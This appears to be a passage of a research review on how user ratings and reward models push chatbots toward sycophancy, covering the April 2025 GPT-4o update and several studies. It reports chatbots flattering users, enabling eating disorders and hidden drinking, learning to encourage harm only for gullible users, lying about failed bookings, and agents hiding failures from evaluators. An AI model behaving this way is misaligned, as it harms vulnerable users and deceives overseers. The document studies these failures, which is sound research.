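A small number of conversations showed signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say they regretted it. Others had adopted an unlikely belief, such as that police were secretly watching them, and some had acted on it.

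The share of thumbs up was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user's actions or value judgements had been distorted. It was above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

This is partly a result of how the researchers identified the cases. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" counts as having acted against their values, and is unlikely to press thumbs up. Writing "you've opened my eyes" may count as a sign that the user has adopted a false belief, but that user sounds satisfied. The ratings therefore add little to what these users had already said.

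A rating given right after a conversation can miss harm that comes later. Suppose a man sends his former girlfriend a message that a chatbot wrote, and she blocks him. If he rated the conversation before sending the message, he probably gave it a thumbs up. To give a useful thumbs down, he has to find out that the message went badly, blame the chatbot at least in part, and return to the conversation. Asking him to rate the conversation again a week later would help.

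If a chatbot convinces a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, he may feel grateful for as long as he believes it. If he quits his job because of it, he may think he had a lucky escape. To find the harm, somebody would have to check whether the belief is true or ask someone who knows him.

The thumbs data also can't show whether users would have preferred a different reply. A user who asks for a ready-made message and gets one may be pleased because the chatbot complied, but might have been just as pleased if it had asked a few questions first. To find out, researchers would need to give similar users different replies to the same request, as Cheng and colleagues did. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

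### A test of Anthropic's reward model

If users like replies that agree with them, a reward model trained on their preferences may learn to score such replies highly. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued in a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on what users prefer. Companies have trained chatbots, including ChatGPT, on users' ratings in this way.

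Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the chatbot to make a decision for them. The researchers told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reply to each conversation ten times and to be as validating and directive as possible. They kept 360 conversations that were especially likely to produce disempowering replies.

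For each of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to see whether disempowering replies became more or less common as N increased.

Neither happened to any great extent, and the reward model left the rate of disempowering replies roughly where it started. For comparison, the researchers also simulated a reward model that always picked a reply that was not disempowering if there was one. If half of the replies to every message were disempowering, this model would pick a disempowering one only when all the available replies were, which would happen about 6% of the time with four replies and almost never with 32.

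This result is better than the thumbs data might suggest, because the reward model had not simply copied users' apparent approval of disempowering conversations. It is also disappointing, because Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it still gave little protection. The two findings are compatible because the reward model compared replies to the same message, while the thumbs came from different people in different conversations.

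Some of the replies that counted as disempowering also look harmless. In one example, a user who had not eaten by 1 p.m. was struggling with a report and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave similar advice but added that the user knew the situation best and asked what sounded doable. The reward model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula, they correspond to about a 73% chance that a person would choose the first reply. That may well be the right choice, since the user was tired and had asked for a decision.

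Opus 4.5 was also inconsistent, sometimes judging two replies differently for no apparent reason. These random errors may have made any preference the reward model has look weaker than it is. The messages were also artificial, and nobody measured whether the replies would have harmed anyone. The test therefore shows that this reward model did not strongly favour or penalise what Opus 4.5 considered disempowering, but it does not show that the reward model is safe.

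### Instructions to be more supportive

Developers can also use written instructions to change how supportive a chatbot is, without any training. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested how far such instructions can go before they do damage. They used 80 artificial messages about stress, eating and body image, loneliness, and alcohol or drugs. In each, the user described an unhealthy habit and asked for something a good assistant should not simply agree to.

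Six models answered every message three times: with no instructions, with instructions to be supportive, empathetic and friendly, and with instructions to validate the user's feelings strongly and use very warm language. GPT-4o scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 144. The averages were:

| | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
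|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Constructive support, such as ways to cope | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Not endorsing or enabling harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognising risks | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggesting help from other people | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeping appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

The moderate instructions made the replies more empathetic with little downside. The stronger ones added no further empathy and made the replies less constructive and less safe. At least by these scores, a developer would gain nothing from the stronger version. Users might still prefer it, but Lalwani and Salam did not ask them.

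The models were instructed to validate feelings, but many replies also validated the behaviour. When a user who drank alone in a garage asked how to hide the bottles from the family, several models gave step-by-step advice. A user who planned to have nothing but water for three days got a brief warning about blood sugar and then tips for hiding their tiredness at work. Either reply could score high on empathy, because a chatbot can describe someone's shame accurately and then help them keep the secret.

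The average also combines very different results from different models. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became much less safe with the strongest instructions, while Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe as before. When a user wanted encouragement to go longer without speaking to anyone, one reply suggested aiming for 30 or 40 days, but Claude and MiniMax declined and explained the risks. Claude's combined score for empathy and constructive support stayed close to the maximum under all three sets of instructions. A chatbot can apparently refuse to take the user's side and still seem caring, at least to another AI model.

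## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had just added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the flattery, but it had changed several other things at the same time.

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

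Some of the flattery was silly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote some, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

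### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the flattering reply loses by 0.20 (0.8 × −0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). If it makes up 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.10. Training would start to favour flattery once the thumbs signal passed 40% of the total, even if both replies' scores on the main signal stayed the same.

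The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and included more recent training data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation in The New York Times, where their team interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

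The version that OpenAI restored complicates both explanations. It dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Some of the sycophancy therefore came before the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings may still have played a part, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, describes them as a normal part of how the company trains models. To isolate their effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the model that differed only in whether they used these ratings, and neither account reports such a comparison.

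The April update also cannot explain most of the serious harm that people have linked to ChatGPT's agreeableness, because the update lasted only a few days and the harm continued through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

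### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a prepared set of messages, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. It compared the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used ChatGPT, and the new version did well.

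The A/B test had much the same weakness as the thumbs signal, because both treated users' immediate approval as a sign of quality. Suppose the old version gets a thumbs up for 75 of every 100 rated replies and the new one gets 80. The extra five could come from better advice or from flattery, and the test results would be the same either way.

Usage was a slightly different measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released. They may have returned because it was useful, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested that people can want a chatbot more without being any better off.

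The best warning came from staff who talked to the model. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. The testers' objections were vague, though, and blocking every update that felt slightly off would block some good ones.

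Oddly, users quickly complained about a model that had done well in the A/B test. Those who complained may have been an unusually vocal minority. They could also see how the model responded to other people. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may well believe it until they see a plan to sell soggy cereal get the same praise. An A/B test that asks people only about their own conversations would miss this.

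### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already run a cleaner test of the effects such ratings can have. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and had it reply to thousands of invented users. Another AI model played these users and gave the replies positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, then repeated the process with new conversations.

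In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. Gemma-2 models also became more harmful, including the largest, which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

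Most real users would not reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2% of users did. The descriptions of these users implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice.

The sensible majority's ratings did not protect the other users, because the chatbot could respond differently to the two groups. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of good advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets 98 thumbs up and one that always encourages gets two, but one that gives each user what they want gets all 100.

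This kind of harm is hard to find in averages. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the models scored the same as before. An A/B test of such a chatbot would also show good results, since nearly everyone would get good advice and the rest would like the harmful replies they got.

The fixes Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the models' scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, this filter led it to talk users out of booking instead.

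The experiment shows what training on bad ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The ratings of Claude described earlier suggest that some real users approve of conversations that could harm them. But real feedback is messier, and real users may not reveal as clearly as the simulated users did that they are easily led.

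### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Later research suggests that ratings are not the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of their training: as base models that only predict text, after they had learned to imitate example replies, and after training on preferences. One of the tests measured social sycophancy, meaning how often a model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's assumptions:

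| Social sycophancy (%) | Base model | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase came from imitating examples. Across their three tests, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The social test is a rough measure for emotional conversations because it counts validating someone's feelings as sycophancy, and a grieving person may need that validation.

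*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 model versions from five families and found that base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues, using a different test, found that base models often gave up correct answers. The studies disagree about base models, but both found sycophancy in models whose further training consisted only of imitating examples.

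Training for warmth is another possible source of sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer had error rates about 8 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user had stated a mistaken belief. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot could therefore make it more sycophantic without using any ratings.

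None of this shows that the thumbs signal was harmless in the April update. The open models learned from prepared pairs of replies rather than from thumbs ratings by users of a popular product. The example replies may also pass on the effects of earlier ratings, because existing models write some of them, at least at OpenAI. If people's preferences had made those models more flattering, a new model could learn flattery from their replies before it was trained on any ratings.

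### How OpenAI says it uses feedback now

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with ratings that people give too early, but long-term satisfaction is still a rating. In its second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

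In August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, but it did not describe the change. It also said that spending less time with ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, but that the company still tracked how often people came back.

The clearest change came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, it fell by 69% in replies to free users and 75% in replies to paying users. These are large improvements, but if OpenAI used similar scores for training and testing, the tests could miss the same flattery that the training scores missed.

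OpenAI also worked with clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's safety tests, the faster version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the model it replaced, though the added warmth may be unrelated. OpenAI was still working to reduce flattery in October 2026, when PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, described the company's growing emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when they are wrong.

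### The retirement of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. More people would probably have chosen it if they could, since most used ChatGPT for free and did not have the option.

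*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "He brings me comfort and calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. A third had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

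Many also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. One told the company, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. People who relied on GPT-4o for support could therefore lose it in the middle of a difficult conversation. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would remain available and how much notice users would get.

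*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, so they represent committed supporters better than ordinary users.

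These people had used GPT-4o for much longer than the few days of the April update, and many valued it for their work or resented losing a choice they had paid for, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as fans of flattery. Those who said it had eased their depression were reporting a benefit, not just that they liked it. They could be right, but like the women who praised their debriefing, they could not know how they would have felt without it.

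Their grief at losing GPT-4o doesn't settle the question either, because people may miss a chatbot that helped them or one they had come to depend on. OpenAI could have learned more by letting a random half of the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o do so for a few more months, and asking both halves about their mood and their contact with other people before and after.

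## What a reward model learns from ratings of support

OpenAI changed too many things in April 2025 for anyone to tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Simple calculations with invented numbers can isolate the effect of ratings on training. They also help show which findings about couples, friends and midwives apply to chatbots, and which depend on the helper being human.

### Choosing the best-rated reply

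Suppose a chatbot writes ten replies to the same message, and the system keeps the one that the user would rate highest. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example with 16 replies, this raises the rating by 1.54 standard deviations on average and changes the expected benefit by 1.54r, where r is the correlation between the two:

| Correlation between rating and benefit (r) | Change in rating | Change in benefit |
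|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| 0.1 | +1.54 | +0.15 |
| −0.2 | +1.54 | −0.31 |

A system that chose directly by benefit would gain the full 1.54, so when r is positive, it is the share of that gain that choosing by ratings achieves.

The possible improvement may be small. If one standard deviation of benefit is 0.3 points on a ten-point distress scale, distress falls by only 0.23 points even with a correlation of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues found that people had about the same emotional health after a month whether they used a warm or a cold version of a chatbot, which suggests that sensible replies may not differ much in their effects.

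It is tempting to take r from a published study. Batenburg and Das found that people who gave a reply higher ratings felt very slightly worse, which corresponds to an r of −0.09 and a loss of 0.14 standard deviations. Given the uncertainty in their estimate, the result could be anything from a loss of 0.48 to a gain of 0.22. But like most published correlations between ratings and benefits, this one compares different people. Training depends on whether a person gets more benefit from the reply that they would rate higher. The two can differ completely:

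| | Rating | Fall in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful user, reply A | 5 | 3 |
| Cheerful user, reply B | 4 | 4 |
| Gloomy user, reply A | 3 | 1 |
| Gloomy user, reply B | 2 | 2 |

Across the four rows, the correlation between ratings and benefit is 0.6. But both users preferred A and benefited more from B, so a system that followed their ratings would choose the less helpful reply for both.

Asking each user to compare two replies keeps cheerful users' generous ratings from distorting the scores. But it doesn't show which reply helps more, because nobody can go through the same bad evening twice with different replies. To find that out, researchers have to assign replies at random and compare groups, and the answer depends on how the replies differ. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth made the chatbot more likeable but didn't affect health, so for that feature the correlation between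 likeability and benefit was close to zero.

Even a strong positive correlation between ratings and benefit doesn't guarantee that training on ratings will help people once it goes beyond choosing among a chatbot's ordinary replies. Suppose 49% of its replies are curt, 50% are considerate and 1% gush. Curt replies are rated 2 and leave distress unchanged, considerate ones are rated 4 and lower it by two points, and gushing ones are rated 5 and raise it by one point. The correlation between rating and benefit is 0.92. Picking the highest-rated of ten replies raises the average benefit from about 1.0 to 1.7 points, because only about one batch in ten contains a gushing reply. But reinforcement learning can teach the chatbot to gush every time, and every reply then raises distress by one point.

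*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, measures the correlation between the proxy and the true goal on the original model's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy produces a model that serves the true goal less well than the original did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the new model close to the original when the correlation is weak.

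### Help that the user does not credit

Suppose the panicking presenter asks a chatbot to look over the slides and mentions being nervous. One reply says that nerves are normal and suggests opening with the budget figure. Another returns the slides with the budget figure at the front and a confusing chart removed. Either reply would lower the next day's distress by two points, but the presenter feels cared for by the first and sees the second as routine editing.

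If the presenter's impression of the sympathetic reply is worth 2.0 on the reward model's scale and their impression of the quiet reply is worth 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 82% of people would choose the sympathetic one. The reward model would learn that sympathy is worth an extra 1.5, although both replies helped equally. The preference would stay the same if the quiet reply lowered distress by three points, one more than the sympathetic reply, because the presenter couldn't know about the extra point. Girme et al. found something similar in couples, whose ratings of a conversation didn't reflect subtle support that predicted progress a year later.

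*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general problem of training an AI on the judgements of people who see only part of what it does. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges the work from a log file. The agent can learn to hide signs of failure, so that the person thinks the work went better than it did. It can also learn to show off its successes. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log and looks the same as no attempt, so the agent may choose a setting that prints a long report, even though the person would prefer not to read one.

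A supportive chatbot could make a similar show of sympathy by opening every reply with a sentence about how hard things must be. Users might grow tired of these sentences and still give lower ratings to replies without them.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) comes close to testing whether people overvalue visible care. Some chatbots in the study displayed a short supportive or expert "thought" before each reply, while others displayed none, and users were asked how empathetic, warm and competent the chatbot seemed. A full test would also have to measure whether the displayed thoughts left users less distressed.

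### One reply for people with different needs

Training on ratings can go wrong even when every user knows what would help them. Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain message need comfort and 40% need a plan, but nothing in the message shows which they need. Each person prefers the reply they need, which gives them a benefit of 1, while the other reply gives them 0.

People then choose comfort in six comparisons out of ten. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices when comfort scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the alternative. Even with this small lead, a chatbot that maximises its score will comfort everyone. The average benefit is 0.6, compared with 1.0 if each person got the right reply.

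With only these two replies, comforting everyone is still the best a chatbot can do without more information. Choosing comfort at random 60% of the time would be worse (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). The reward model does real damage when there is a good compromise. Suppose a third reply combines a little comfort with a short plan and gives everyone a benefit of 0.8:

| | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit | Average chance of beating the other replies |
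|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Comfort and plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plan | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The compromise does the most good on average, but the reward model ranks comfort first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that this happens in general. If people compare every pair of replies equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as whether a user needs comfort or a plan.

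Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps American pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may keep a few others from going to college. Comparisons show which reply people prefer but not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot always reveal which reply has the highest average benefit. The ranking is correct if people's disagreements are random noise that affects every reply alike, but a need for comfort raises the value of some replies and lowers that of others.

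People also disagree about what a chatbot should do in a crisis. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. In the past year, about half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Immediately connecting the person to a human came first for 21.8% of participants and last for 24.8%.

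Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked replies that offered crisis resources or a human 1.30 places higher on average than replies that kept the conversation going. Among those with at least two signs of high risk, the difference was 0.07. If developers pooled everyone's choices, people at lower risk would influence how a chatbot treats people at higher risk. That might be better for people at higher risk, because someone in a crisis may not prefer the reply that keeps them safe. But the pooled score would depend on the mix of people who answered, regardless of which reply was better.

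A user's message often contains clues about what they need. In an experiment described earlier, people seeking comfort mentioned more emotions than people seeking a new perspective. A reward model can learn such clues from ratings because its input includes the user's message as well as the reply. If a chatbot could identify the right need 80% of the time, the average benefit in the first example would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

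Developers can also check how much hidden context their data contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. In their data, some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Differences between replies explained 53% of the variation in scores when the models were trained on both sets, compared with 89% and 77% when they were trained on each set alone. A similarly low figure for messages from upset users would suggest that people want different things, though it wouldn't show what they want.

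### What the rater has not seen

Someone who presses thumbs up right after a reply doesn't yet know how the next day will go. Suppose the presenter's distress is 8 out of 10. A warm chat lowers it to 5 that evening, but it rises to 6 by morning. A practice run lowers it only to 7 at first, but it falls to 4 by morning. The warm chat would get the better rating that evening, even though the practice run would help more by the time of the talk.

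The presenter has also seen only what happened after one reply. Showing two replies side by side doesn't solve this, because a person who has read them but not acted on them can only predict which would help.

People may also credit a reply for a recovery that would have happened anyway, as the women in Melbourne may have done with their debriefing. This matters less for training, which depends on differences between replies. If users give a warm reply and a practical one the same credit for a natural recovery, both ratings rise equally and the error cancels out. It would distort training only if people gave one type of reply more credit, perhaps because a warm conversation is easier to remember as the thing that helped. Delay doesn't cancel out this way, because some replies take longer to work than others.

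### Debt and shame when the helper is a machine

Most of the evidence on ratings and benefits is about human helpers, and some of the reasons their help can backfire may not apply to chatbots. In *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, 91.9% of Chinese participants said they feel indebted because they feel guilty about burdening their helper. People may feel less of this guilt with a chatbot, because it doesn't give up free time to listen. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% of respondents had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry someone, about twice the share who cited the cost of professional help. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that users wanted support without the risk of judgement or rejection.

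Direct evidence on indebtedness comes from the workplace. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhai and Qu in which employees felt less indebted and more independent when they got help from AI instead of colleagues. This also led them to seek more help from AI.

People also worry less about what a chatbot thinks of them, but this may not make its support more effective. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them and then listened to a recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5), and they felt less anxious and stressed. In a more realistic experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and got a reply from a real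 person or a chatbot. Those who got the chatbot's reply were again less afraid of being judged (1.39 against 1.74), but they were no less anxious, stressed or upset. Perhaps few of them had feared judgement enough for reducing that fear to make them feel better.

People can feel ashamed of getting help from a machine. Some users in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* were embarrassed that software had comforted them. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine getting help with a client presentation. Help they had asked for seemed more threatening to their sense of competence from ChatGPT (2.37) than from a colleague (1.83). Help they had not asked for seemed more threatening still, and about equally so from ChatGPT (2.70) and a colleague (2.83).

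That is a reason to doubt that asking a machine for help spares people's pride, although asking for help with a presentation is very different from asking for comfort. People probably feel less indebted when they get help from a chatbot than from another person, but they don't necessarily feel less ashamed.

A bigger difference from couples is that chatbot users usually ask for a reply and then read it, so they can hardly miss it. A husband can take over the school run without mentioning it, but a chatbot that only writes text has few such opportunities. It can still help in ways users don't recognise, such as leaving out a frightening statistic or telling a story that changes how they see their situation. There seems to be no published experiment on invisible support from a chatbot. The problem may grow as AI agents do more tasks in the background, because quietly moving a meeting away from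 exam week is much like taking over the school run.

### What ratings get right

For some users, a rating given right after the conversation comes at the right time. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, more than half of respondents often used AI to get through a moment of intense distress. Someone in that state may mainly need to feel better within the hour, and can say by then whether the conversation helped.

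Feeling understood may also be a benefit in itself, especially for lonely people. In *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026), 279 people vented to what they believed was either an AI or a person, though AI wrote all the replies. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in the two groups. Because everyone vented and got replies, some of the relief may have come from the venting itself or from the passing of time. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a reason for caution, since people felt more understood by the warmer chatbots but were no less lonely after a month.

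Ratings can also catch replies that are cold, careless or wrong. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, reports of bad outcomes after conversations correlated with generic or repetitive replies (0.37) and with excessive agreement (0.39), while reports of good outcomes correlated with warmth (0.36). These are self-reports, but they suggest that a thumbs down for a canned reply is useful feedback.

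The same people ranked honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities, at 4.46 out of 5, and warmth as the least important, at 3.99. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to advisers who approved of their conduct, which seems to conflict with this ranking, but they also trusted those advisers' integrity more. People can sincerely want honesty and still reward flattery if they mistake it for honesty.

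In at least one case, people's approval of a suggestion was a poor guide to whether they acted on it. Of those who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, 97.9% thought it should do so, but people who got this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% CI 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 95% CI 1.34 to 3.49). Chatbots may have made the two suggestions to different people, so the survey can't show which works better.

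### When the rater is not the person in distress

Many reward models are trained on ratings from paid annotators, who have no stake in the user's quarrel and less reason to enjoy hearing that the user was right. Annotators can also look for subtle help, as the trained observers of couples did. But they know even less than the user about what happened next, and they have to guess whether a stranger wanted comfort or a plan. If they guess comfort 80% of the time when only 60% of users want it, comfort's Bradley–Terry lead over a plan grows from 0.41 to 1.39, and the reward model overstates users' preference for comfort.

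Annotators also miss how the user feels about talking to a machine. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI's short empathic messages outperformed human ones by 0.55 standard deviations, but most participants in such studies neither knew who had written the messages nor had a choice. Before Shi and colleagues' own experiments, participants expected humans to be more judgemental than AI, but also more emotionally supportive. Those expectations affect how a reply feels to the user, and an annotator who reads it later doesn't share them.

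### How much of the argument survives

The problem of different needs carries over best from human helpers to chatbots because it requires only that people who send similar messages need different things. It doesn't depend on debt, pride or whether help is visible. A chatbot could reduce the loss by asking users what they need, which the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues considered important (4.07 out of 5). In the example with three replies, asking would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the user's benefit by less than 0.2, the difference between the compromise and a perfect match. But a reward model that scores one reply at a time may undervalue a question, since most of the benefit comes from the reply after it.

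Delayed effects are also still a problem, except for people who mainly need immediate relief. The objection that people can't rate help they don't notice is weaker for chatbots than for spouses, at least while chatbots mostly write text that people have asked for.

The selection formula holds for any helper, so the uncertainty is about the correlation r. It is probably positive when the choice is between a considerate reply and a dismissive or mistaken one, but it may be close to zero or negative when the choice is between agreeing with users and telling them something useful that they don't want to hear. When Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to select among up to 32 replies, the rate of disempowering replies barely changed, as would be expected if r were near zero. If chatbots now write few dismissive replies, more of the choices will be between agreeable replies and useful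 ones, and ratings may become a worse guide as chatbots improve.

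## Training signals other than the immediate rating

Researchers have proposed several signals to replace or supplement the immediate rating. Most address only some of its four main problems: users don't notice some of the help they get, they differ in what they need, some effects come later, and the rating doesn't compare the reply they got with the one they didn't.

### Measuring distress later

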